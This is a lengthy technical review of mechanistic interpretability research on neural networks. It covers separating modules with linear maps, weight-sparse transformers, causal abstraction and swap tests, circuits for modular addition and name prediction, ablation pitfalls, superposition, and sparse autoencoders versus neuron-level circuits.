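In the softplus networks, 74 per cent of the neurons varied mainly during one of the two tasks, so a researcher could find the modules by looking at neurons. In the tanh networks, 30 per cent of the neurons also seemed specialised, but ablating them did as much unintended damage as intended damage. A search for a better grouping of neurons raised the score only to 0.08. Someone who tested only neurons would have missed the tanh networks' modules for these tasks. (A rotation is a kind of linear map, so the softplus score should not fall from 0.73 to 0.70. The search for the best map is imperfect.)

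A flexible map might create a separation that the network does not have. Saha and colleagues checked for this in the motion and colour networks. In this test, the learned maps scored 0.26 on average, compared with 0.001 for random maps with the same amount of stretching and 0.01 for maps trained on shuffled answers. The separation therefore depends on something in the network as well as on the method's flexibility.

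The method also failed, as one would expect, when both tasks required the network to compare the strength of two stimuli and one task added a delay or an irrelevant second set of stimuli. The best score at any setting was about 0.05 for softplus networks and 0.00 for tanh networks. A network that used one comparison part for both tasks would produce this result, since damage to that part would impair both. The result also fits the earlier finding that networks share weights when tasks share inputs and outputs. A double dissociation between whole tasks cannot detect a part that both tasks use, so a researcher would have to compare the shared step with some other step, such as remembering a stimulus during the delay.

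Even a successful separation can leave much of the computation unexplained. In the motion and colour networks, ablating the remainder lowered accuracy on both tasks from 87 to about 72 per cent. The remainder therefore helps with both tasks, though nobody has described how.

### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to image and language models that other researchers had trained. For images, they tried to separate content (what a picture shows) from style (its colours, textures and artistic manner). They made training images by rendering 800 photographs in 800 artistic styles. They trained *Q* so that versions of the same photograph were close together in the content block and images in the same style were close together in the style block.

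They tested the blocks by retrieval on new images. For each image, they found its 99 nearest neighbours in the content block and in the style block, and counted how many shared its content or style. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, neighbours in the style block shared the image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content block did. Neighbours in the content block shared the image's content about 5 times as often as those in the style block. With a rotation the ratios were 7.2 and 2.6, and with whole neurons they were 1.1 and 1.0, which is almost no separation. Most of the other image models followed the same pattern, but in the ResNet family the ratios were close to 1 even after a linear map.

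They tried to separate meaning from syntax in language models, using paraphrases and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different words. A score of 0 means the intended block retrieves matching sentences no better than the other block, and 1 means only the intended block retrieves them. These are the scores for the single nearest neighbour in GPT-2 XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

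| Level | Syntax | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Separate neurons | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| After a bounded linear map | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Paraphrases often share many words, as Saha and colleagues acknowledge, so the result for meaning is less impressive than it looks. The result for syntax is more surprising because sentences with the same structure had few words in common.

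The vision and language experiments measure retrieval, although the abstract describes the results as dissociations "under subspace ablation". The appendix reports ablations that test behaviour, but only for the recurrent networks, and the discussion lists such tests for image models as a next step. One such test would remove the content block and check whether the model stops recognising objects but can still judge textures.

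This gap matters because a network can contain information in a form that it does not use. In the motion and colour networks, one direction predicted motion strength well and another did the same for colour, yet removing either changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The retrieval results show that the models contain separable information about content and style, or syntax and meaning, but not yet that separate computations use it.

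The experiments also start with two functions that a person has chosen, and train the blocks to represent them. When the researchers replaced the real content and style labels with random ones, the ratios stayed near 1, so the method does not separate arbitrary labels. But it can only confirm a division that someone has already thought of, and Saha and colleagues leave open whether it extends to more than two functions. Every pair of functions that researchers try could separate cleanly even if the network cannot be divided into a complete set of parts, as when three functions share two numbers.

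### Networks trained to have few connections

Researchers can train a network under constraints that all but force it to form modules, instead of searching for modules in an ordinary network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code. They kept most of the weights at zero by zeroing all but the largest in each matrix after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron could interact directly with only a few others.

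They then measured how much of a model it takes to do each of 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed everything outside it at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model that predicted code equally well overall. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

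The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later in the network uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the position where the closing mark belongs.

Another circuit determines whether a list needs one or two closing brackets. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close too few brackets. The complete sparse model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. The researchers had thus used a description of a few parts to predict an unexpected failure of the whole model.

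*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) analyzes models at the level of single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights could be explained individually, far more than in dense models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, forcing more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They analysed only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several neurons that also did other things. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally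 defy simple description".

The results are only indirect evidence that ordinary, dense networks have parts. Small, separable circuits can perform part of the task of predicting code, so the task itself doesn't require entangled computation, but the results don't establish that a dense network contains the same circuits. The inefficiency of sparse models is a reason to doubt that it does, because an entangled solution may make better use of the same weights.

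Dense networks may still have such circuits despite the sixteenfold difference. Gao and colleagues built their circuits from individual neurons and channels, which corresponds to the strictest of the three levels. A compact circuit along slanted directions would look large by this measure, just as the tanh networks seemed to have no modules. In *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026) argue for hardware with limited communication between its nodes, and call the poor interpretability of deep networks a direct consequence of dense interconnection. Their case is weakened because a densely connected network can still have separable subspaces.

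Gao and colleagues made a first attempt to connect sparse and dense models by training one alongside the other, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. They changed one channel in the sparse model that represents the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both results suggest that the dense model contains a direction that works like the sparse model's channel. But the training had pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, and changing a single channel reveals little about whether the rest of the circuit has a counterpart in the dense model.

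## Whether the described parts add up to the behaviour

Researchers can find parts that separate cleanly and still be unable to explain what the whole network does. Recomposition is the claim that descriptions of the parts together account for the whole. To test it, researchers need a standard for when an explanation matches a network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it matches the network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the intermediate steps. Suppose one person adds up the numbers from 1 to 4 one at a time, getting 1, 3, 6 and then 10. Another multiplies 4 by 5 and halves the result. The second method predicts the first person's answer for a list of any length, but it misdescribes every step that person took to reach it.

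Steps are harder to compare in a network because an explanation contains values such as "the sum so far is 6", while a layer contains hundreds of numbers. Researchers need a rule for translating between the two, and they disagree about which rules to allow.

### Swapping values between runs

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a framework called causal abstraction to define what it takes for a network to implement an algorithm. In practice, researchers test whether a network meets this definition.

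1. They write down an algorithm that the network might follow, including its intermediate values.
2. They propose which part of the network holds each of those values.
3. They run the network on one input, but replace the activations of one part with those from a run on another input.
4. They make the matching swap in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it computes (*a* + *b*) + *c*, with certain activations holding *a* + *b*. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replaces those activations with the ones from a run on 4, 7 and 9. In the proposed algorithm, this swap changes *a* + *b* from 3 to 11 and leaves *c* at 3, so the output should be 14. A different output would suggest that the activations hold something else.

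| What the swapped activations hold | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 11 + 3 = 14 |
| Only *a* | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| Only *b* | 1 + 7 + 3 = 11 |
| The complete sum | 20 |
| Nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Researchers repeat this for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes this accuracy as a graded measure of faithfulness.

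Even a perfect score would leave some doubt about the steps. Suppose the layer stores *a* and *b* as two separate numbers, and a later layer adds all three numbers at once. The sum *a* + *b* then lies along the direction (1, 1), and swapping the activations along that direction also gives 14. The researcher has done the addition by choosing that direction, and the network never computes *a* + *b* as a separate step. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that a network and an algorithm can agree under all matching swaps while it remains unclear where the network represents each value.

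But slanted directions are often necessary. Geiger and colleagues discuss networks that are given two pairs of objects and classify whether the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. A natural algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Earlier researchers could not match these intermediate results to sets of neurons in a trained network, but they could after rotating a layer's activations. The two-job network described earlier had the same property.

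### Checking every step

In *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) propose a standard that tests the intermediate values directly. It requires translating activations into the terms of the explanation and back. An explanation must then pass four kinds of test, which they call axioms.

| | One step at a time | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the intermediate values | Component equivalence | Prefix equivalence |
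| Replace the network's steps with the explanation's and compare the final outputs | Component replaceability | Prefix replaceability |

The right-hand column is necessary because small errors can accumulate. If an explanation has ten steps that are each right 95 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all ten will be right only about 60 per cent of the time. If the errors are not independent, the figure could be as low as 50 per cent.

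Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a small transformer they had trained to classify logical formulas as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. Each formula has ten clauses, such as "*x* or not *y*", and up to five variables. A formula is satisfiable if some assignment of true and false to its variables makes every clause true. The network classified 99.76 per cent of test formulas correctly.

They found that the first layer gathers the two halves of each clause in one place. In the second layer, 34 neurons respond to formulas satisfied by particular assignments, and strong activity in any of these neurons makes the network answer "satisfiable". Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so the network can check them all.

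The simpler of two descriptions of the 34 neurons gives each neuron a list of assignments and predicts that the neuron will be active if any of them satisfies the formula. The more complex description uses decision trees, which allow some assignments to make a neuron less active. The table shows upper estimates of the error rates.

| Description of the neurons | Formulas where it gets the neurons' activity wrong | Formulas where using it changes the network's answer |
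|---|---|---|
| Lists of assignments | 31% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18% | 1.3% |

The simpler description reproduces the network's answers better but predicts what happens inside it less accurately, so a researcher who checked only the outputs would have preferred it. Even the decision trees are wrong about at least one neuron on nearly a fifth of formulas. These errors rarely affect the answer, because several neurons can detect the same satisfiable formula.

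Palumbo and colleagues also had to set the active neurons to a higher value than the threshold they used to count a neuron as active. Without this adjustment, using the descriptions changed up to 25 per cent of the answers with decision trees and 13 per cent with lists. Describing neurons only as "active" or "inactive" therefore leaves out how active they are, which affects the answers.

### Adding numbers on a circle

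Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known complete explanation of a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They studied small transformers that do modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. Their main network used a modulus of 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. It had one attention layer with four heads and one MLP layer with 512 neurons.

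They found that the network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For a chosen whole number *k*, let *w* = 2π*k*/113. The algorithm has three steps.

1. The starting numbers for the tokens *a* and *b* encode the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), using identities such as cos *w*(*a* + *b*) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*.
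3. The final weights give each possible answer *c* a score based on cos *w*(*a* + *b* − *c*), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

The network does this for five values of *k* (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds the scores. A single value would leave near-ties. With *k* = 14 alone, for example, the correct answer scores 1 and the answer eight places further on scores 0.998. If all five values count equally, the totals are 5 and about 1.4.

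Nanda and colleagues tested the explanation in several ways. The weights from the MLP neurons to the output depend almost entirely on ten directions, one sine and one cosine for each value of *k*. When the researchers removed these ten directions from the neurons' activations, the loss rose from almost zero to 5.27, worse than random guessing. When they kept only these ten, the loss fell to half its original value. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons with simple formulas in sines and cosines, which raised the loss by 3 per cent and left accuracy unchanged.

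This is strong evidence for recomposition, because the description accounts for nearly all of the network's behaviour and explains why the parts work together. But the description is incomplete. The algorithm performs better than the network because it leaves out something else the network does, which slightly increases the network's errors.

Palumbo and colleagues point out that these tests examined the steps one at a time, so errors could still have accumulated. They then tested the steps together, and the explanation passed, but the result depended on what they counted as a match. When they treated intermediate values as equal if they had the same effect on later steps, the match was perfect on their test data. When they instead required the values at the second step to agree after rounding to one decimal place, the explanation failed on essentially every input. The explanation therefore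 captures the information in the activations that later steps use, but not the activations' exact values.

A network's ability to add does not reveal which algorithm it uses. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), later researchers found that some transformers trained on modular addition use the "Clock" algorithm, which resembles reading a clock, while others use one called "Pizza". Larger models may use other algorithms. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the language model Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts.

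### Finding the right name in GPT-2 small

The modular addition network does only one task, which has just 12,769 possible inputs. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied one behaviour of a general language model, GPT-2 small. The behaviour is the name task from the first section, in which the model has to predict that Mary, not John, receives the drink. A simple algorithm for this task is to find all the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other.

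Wang and colleagues found the circuit by working backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output along particular routes with its output on a similar sentence with different names, and measured how much this changed how likely the model was to predict the right name. After finding the heads that write the answer, they looked for the heads that influence those, and so on. The final circuit has 26 heads of seven types.

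| Type of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | Detect that a name has occurred before and record its position |
| Previous-token heads | Attach information about a name to the word that follows it |
| Induction heads | Use that information to detect the repeated name in another way |
| S-inhibition heads | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name movers | Copy the remaining name to the output |
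| Negative name movers | Make the names they attend to less likely, perhaps so that the model is less overconfident |
| Backup name movers | Copy the remaining name if the name movers stop working |

They tested some of these descriptions individually. If a name mover copies names, any name fed into it should be among its top five outputs. This happened more than 95 per cent of the time for the three name movers and less than 20 per cent of the time for an average head.

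To test the circuit as a whole, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside the 26-head circuit with its average over similar sentences. The model's preference for the right name fell from 3.56 to 3.10, which is 87 per cent of its original value. But they left all the MLP layers in place, and the model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is removed. The 26 heads therefore account for the behaviour only in combination with layers that nobody had described.

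The circuit also failed a stricter test. If it contains everything the model uses for the task, then removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should have the same effect on both. This held for randomly chosen groups of heads and for whole types of head. But when Wang and colleagues searched for groups that would produce different effects, they found differences of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the model's original score.

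They also compared their circuit with a simpler one that lacked the backup and negative heads. The simpler circuit's score was within 0.1 of the full model's, while the 26-head circuit's was 0.46 away. But the simpler circuit was much less complete, since removing heads at random was enough to show that some were missing. A circuit can therefore recover more of the model's behaviour and still be a worse account of the model.

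The explanation did help to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23 per cent of the time, compared with 0.7 per cent on ordinary prompts. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

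### Attribution graphs

Finding a circuit by hand is slow, and the researcher has to choose a task first. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced a more automatic method in *Circuit Tracing*, and Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal features influenced one another and the output.

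The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, networks trained to imitate those layers using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, give the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. One feature might represent the player and another might represent sport, and together they might activate a later feature for a discussion of basketball.

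The replacement model is only a rough copy of the original. In tests on an 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To draw a graph for one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add correction terms for the difference and copy the original model's attention patterns. The corrected version gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but it would do so whatever the features were, so the match is not evidence that the features explain the output. Because the attention patterns are copied, the graph also does not explain why the attention heads attended to the positions they did.

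Better evidence comes from changing the features in the original model. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the features for Texas with those for California in the prompt about the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". Causal abstraction requires this kind of swap, and the result supports the description of that step.

Lindsey and colleagues judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and reported that even these successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The rest may require better tools, or it may not be describable in terms of a few interacting features. The success rate alone is not enough to tell which.

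### When the rest of the network reacts

Removing a part reliably measures its contribution only if the other parts still work as they did before. Wang and colleagues removed all the name movers at once and expected the circuit to fail, but the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 per cent because eight other heads took over the copying. If the name movers normally contribute 3 points to that preference, and the backup heads supply 2.8 points when the name movers are removed, the measured loss would be only 0.2 points.

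Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, had taught the model to cope with missing heads. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same kind of compensation in language models trained without dropout. When they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for some of the loss.

Some of this compensation may occur without backup parts. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to reduce the probability of the model's most likely next token. These layers may reduce it less when an ablation has already weakened that token. GPT-2 small also rescales the residual stream to a standard size before it computes the output. For example, if two components contribute 3 and 4 in directions at right angles, their combined length is 5. If rescaling keeps the total length at 5, removing the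 3 increases the remaining 4 to 5, although the component that produced it has not changed.

Ablating a single part is misleading when other parts compensate for its loss, but this compensation does not show that a network has no separable parts. McGrath and colleagues describe layers as relatively loosely coupled, since ablating one affects only a small number of later layers. A description of the network could include these reactions, just as a description of a hospital's power supply would include the generator that starts when the mains fails. This would make the description longer, and researchers can discover the backups only by removing several parts together.

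The result also depends on how researchers remove a part. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* identifies six choices:

- how finely to divide the network;
- whether to remove components or the connections between them;
- what to put in their place;
- whether to do this at every token or only at certain ones;
- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one;
- whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it.

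Each of the earlier circuit studies that the paper compares differs from all the others in at least one of these choices. (Some methods add a further requirement, that researchers can remove any subset of the unneeded components.)

The result of an ablation can depend on the replacement value. Suppose a component outputs 10 on half of the prompts and 12 on the rest, and a later component works properly only when it receives at least 8. The later component keeps working under mean ablation, which supplies 11, but fails under zero ablation, which supplies 0. An experimenter might conclude from mean ablation that the first component is unimportant and from zero ablation that it is essential. Both results are correct, but mean ablation tests whether the variation between 10 and 12 matters, while zero ablation tests whether the output as a whole matters.

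For this reason, a figure such as 87 per cent means little unless the reader knows what method produced it. Even the choice between damaging a normal run and repairing a damaged one can greatly change the result for a single head, as in the experiments in the first section.

Replacing activations can also put the network in a state that no real input produces. Suppose a layer represents angles, as in modular addition, so that its natural activations lie on a circle of radius 1. One input gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Copying the first number of (1, 0) into (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) proves that, for most shapes the natural activations can form, exchanging individual coordinates will produce a point outside the shape if researchers try enough combinations. The later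 layers were not trained on such activations, so their response may reveal little about what they normally do.

### Maps that do the work themselves

The most serious objection to causal abstraction is that if researchers may use any reversible map between algorithm and network, however complicated, they can match almost any algorithm for a task to any network that performs it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove this in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), assuming that each layer keeps all inputs distinct, that suitable activations in each layer can produce every possible output, and that the network is large enough to fit the algorithm.

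If a layer keeps all inputs distinct, a sufficiently flexible map can identify the input from the layer's activations and then calculate any intermediate value in the algorithm, even one the network never calculates. After a swap, the map can convert the new values back into whichever activations make the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires. Every swap then succeeds because the map has carried out the algorithm itself.

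Sutter and colleagues also found such maps in practice. They trained maps between a simple algorithm for the name task and Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The algorithm's one intermediate value records the order in which the names appear. With a flexible enough map, the swaps succeeded 100 per cent of the time even in models with random weights, which cannot do the task. On the task of comparing two pairs, the swaps succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time in networks with random weights.

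A high score on the swapping test is therefore evidence that a network follows an algorithm only if researchers restrict the map. They usually allow only linear maps, such as the rotations from the previous section. In the largest Pythia model, linear maps scored higher as the model learned the task, roughly in line with its ability, while the most flexible map was nearly perfect throughout training. This suggests that linear maps' scores depend more on what the network has learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues say they are inclined to favour linear maps but cannot formally justify doing so.

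Sutter and colleagues also found limits to the problem. A flexible map trained on sentences with one set of names failed on sentences with another set. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that a learned map will work on new inputs. On the comparison task, the maps never got beyond about 50 per cent for an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. They think the map was not powerful enough.

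Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but draw a different conclusion from it. They grant that a network implements an algorithm under any map, because the map lets researchers control the network in the way the algorithm predicts. But they deny that every such implementation is a good explanation. In one of their examples, a circuit finds the answer to the comparison task in a single step. It also records whether the first pair matches but never uses this information. If the map is flexible enough, the circuit counts as an implementation of the two-step algorithm, although few people would explain its answers that way.

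Geiger and colleagues argue that a good explanation should also predict what the network will do in new situations. If a network learns a general procedure for comparing pairs of shapes and faces, it should be able to apply that procedure to arrows. If the explanation's success depends on a contrived map, there is little reason to expect the network to do this. They cite researchers who used linear maps to find meaningful variables in language models and then predicted the models' behaviour on new versions of a task.

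This reply gives researchers a practical test, and the flexible map's failure on new names shows that the test can expose a bad explanation. But the evidence for recomposition then depends on which new cases researchers try. Researchers who accept this reply must also accept that matching swaps are not enough to establish how a network works.

Recent papers mostly keep the restriction to simple maps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps that cannot enlarge the activations, and *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) reads each concept from the activations with a linear map. These restrictions prevent the map from doing much of the computation, but they could also cause researchers to miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues point to small recurrent networks that store sequences in a form no linear map can separate.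 They knew of no such case in a large pretrained language model, although most researchers have used only linear maps to look for variables there.

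## Neurons or learned directions as the parts

Researchers must choose a network's parts before they can test whether those parts add up to its behaviour. In an MLP layer, the two main candidates are the neurons, which come with the architecture, and a set of directions in the activations, which a second network learns to find. After 2022 much of the field moved from neurons to learned directions, but in 2026 several groups argued that neurons were better parts than most people had thought.

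### Why researchers gave up on neurons

A single neuron would be a convenient part because anyone can read its activation and weights directly. But some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write short explanations of the neurons in the language model GPT-2. According to the essay *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, these explanations captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. Cammarata recalls that in another study from that year, the median neuron of a small language model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, which meant that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

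The essay insists that polysemanticity is an observation and that several things could cause it. A network might store its features along slanted directions, like the two-job network, although it has enough neurons for all of them. Its neurons might also compute something useful that looks odd from outside. A layer can multiply *x* and *y*, for example, by using the identity

*xy* = (*x* + *y*)²/4 − (*x* − *y*)²/4.

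A neuron that helps compute the first square responds when either input is large, so it appears to have two meanings, even though the layer handles only two quantities. A neuron may also appear to have several meanings because it tracks one concept that the researcher does not know. One commenter on the essay imagines someone who has never studied thermodynamics looking at a neuron that tracks entropy. The neuron responds both to heat and to gases mixing, so the observer concludes that it must be polysemantic.

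### Five features in two dimensions

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which they called superposition. This explanation persuaded most of the field. A layer of two numbers has room for only two directions at right angles, so a third feature has to overlap with at least one of the others. Reading one feature then picks up a little of the features that overlap with it, which is called interference.

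They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features *x* into a shorter list *h* and then recover it:

*h* = *Wx*
recovered features = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*).

Each column of *W* is the direction for one feature, and multiplying *h* by *W*ᵀ measures how far *h* points along each direction. When the constants *b* are negative, the ReLU removes small amounts of interference.

With five features and two dimensions, the network kept more features when each was present less often. When all of them were always present, it kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

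Neighbouring directions in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart and have an overlap of 0.31, while directions that are not neighbours have an overlap of −0.81. If every direction has length 1 and every constant in *b* is −0.31, the network recovers the following values.

| Features present, each with value 1 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
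| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A single feature is recovered with a somewhat reduced value, and no absent feature is detected. Recovery fails completely when features 1 and 3 are present together, because their directions add up to a vector in the direction of feature 2. The layer then holds exactly the same numbers as if feature 2 were present alone with value 0.62, so no method of reading the layer could tell the two cases apart.

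Such failures are rare when the features are rare. If two independent features are each present half the time, both are present in a third of the cases where at least one is. If each is present 1 per cent of the time, that share falls to 0.5 per cent. Storing the extra feature therefore helps the network a good deal and seldom causes a failure. Large layers have a further advantage, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

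The ReLU is essential for recovering features that share a single dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, consider two such features. As the features become rarer, a ReLU can recover both almost perfectly, while any linear method leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

If real networks work like this, polysemantic neurons are unavoidable, because there are more features than neurons. But the parts would still exist. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be "noisily simulating" a larger and much sparser one, in which every feature has its own neuron. They tentatively define a feature as a property that a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron for. On this view, a researcher could identify the larger network's parts by finding the right directions in the trained network instead of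 examining its individual neurons.

The toy models show that superposition can happen, but Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results would apply to real networks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still calls superposition in large language models a hypothesis.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If features lie along unknown directions, researchers need a way to find those directions. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first.

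1. Run the model on a large amount of text and record the activations of one layer.
2. Multiply each list of activations by a matrix called the encoder. This gives a much longer list, with one number for each entry in a dictionary of directions.
3. Keep the *K* largest numbers and set the others to zero.
4. Multiply each surviving number by its entry's direction and add up the results, which gives a reconstruction of the original activations.
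5. Adjust the encoder and the directions to make the reconstruction more accurate, and repeat.
6. Collect the passages of text that activate each entry most strongly, and describe what they have in common.

The reconstruction is therefore a sum,

activations ≈ *c*₁*d*₁ + *c*₂*d*₂ + … + a constant,

where the *d*s are the dictionary's directions and at most *K* of the *c*s are nonzero. For the pentagon network, a sparse autoencoder with five entries and *K* = 1 should learn the five directions, because most of the points it sees lie along one of them. It could then rewrite the pair (0.31, 0.95) as "feature 2, with value 1".

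This procedure assumes that features add, so that "informal" and "about music" together produce the sum of their directions. It also assumes that each feature keeps the same direction whatever else is present, and that only a few features are present at once. Elhage and colleagues give a reason to expect features to add. A neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a direction. A feature stored in a more complicated way would take several layers to read.

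The sparse autoencoder cannot confirm these assumptions, however, because it expresses any activations as a sum of a few directions. Its reconstruction will be poor if the assumptions are badly wrong, and in practice there is always some error, but it produces a list of tidy features partly because it is trained to do so.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) tested sparse autoencoders against a known answer in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a small language model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at a time. This made the neurons far easier to describe than those of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Each active neuron adds its own direction to the layer's output, so the output is a sum of eight directions, which a sparse autoencoder trained on that output should recover.

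The sparse autoencoder had the correct dictionary size and *K*. On average, the closest direction it found had a cosine similarity of 0.47 with the true one, where 1 is a perfect match. A dictionary of random directions would score about 0.24. A transcoder, which learns to imitate the layer's computation instead of rebuilding its output, scored 0.71. Neither result is reassuring, because the conditions were about as favourable as possible.

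Korznikov and colleagues then trained an ordinary dense layer to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the dense layer ended up mixing about 150 of the sparse ones. So compressing a layer of a language model can produce the mixing that superposition predicts, at least when researchers train the dense layer to copy a sparse one. Researchers later disputed whether ordinary training does the same.

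### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier studies had found that circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were much smaller than circuits built from neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons should have used the activations of an MLP layer's neurons instead of the entries of the layer's output. A single active neuron changes nearly all of those entries, so a mechanism that involves one neuron would seem to involve thousands of parts.

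In the language model Llama 3.1 8B, switching from the outputs to the neurons themselves made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues also replaced a noisy method of estimating each neuron's contribution with one that treats the network as linear around a given input. Together the two changes closed the gap. On a test of subject–verb agreement (whether "the athlete that the managers like" takes "does" or "do"), about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly when the rest were held at their averages, and removing those 200 neurons almost eliminated the preference.

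They also repeated the study in which a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a large influence on the answer and picked out 23 with informative descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Strengthening or weakening any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. On most of 50 similar questions, adjusting a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

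This is good evidence that neurons are no worse than learned features as parts for these tasks. But Arora and colleagues concede that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret, and they chose the 23 by hand. They would like a principled way to sort neurons into clusters, and *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours.

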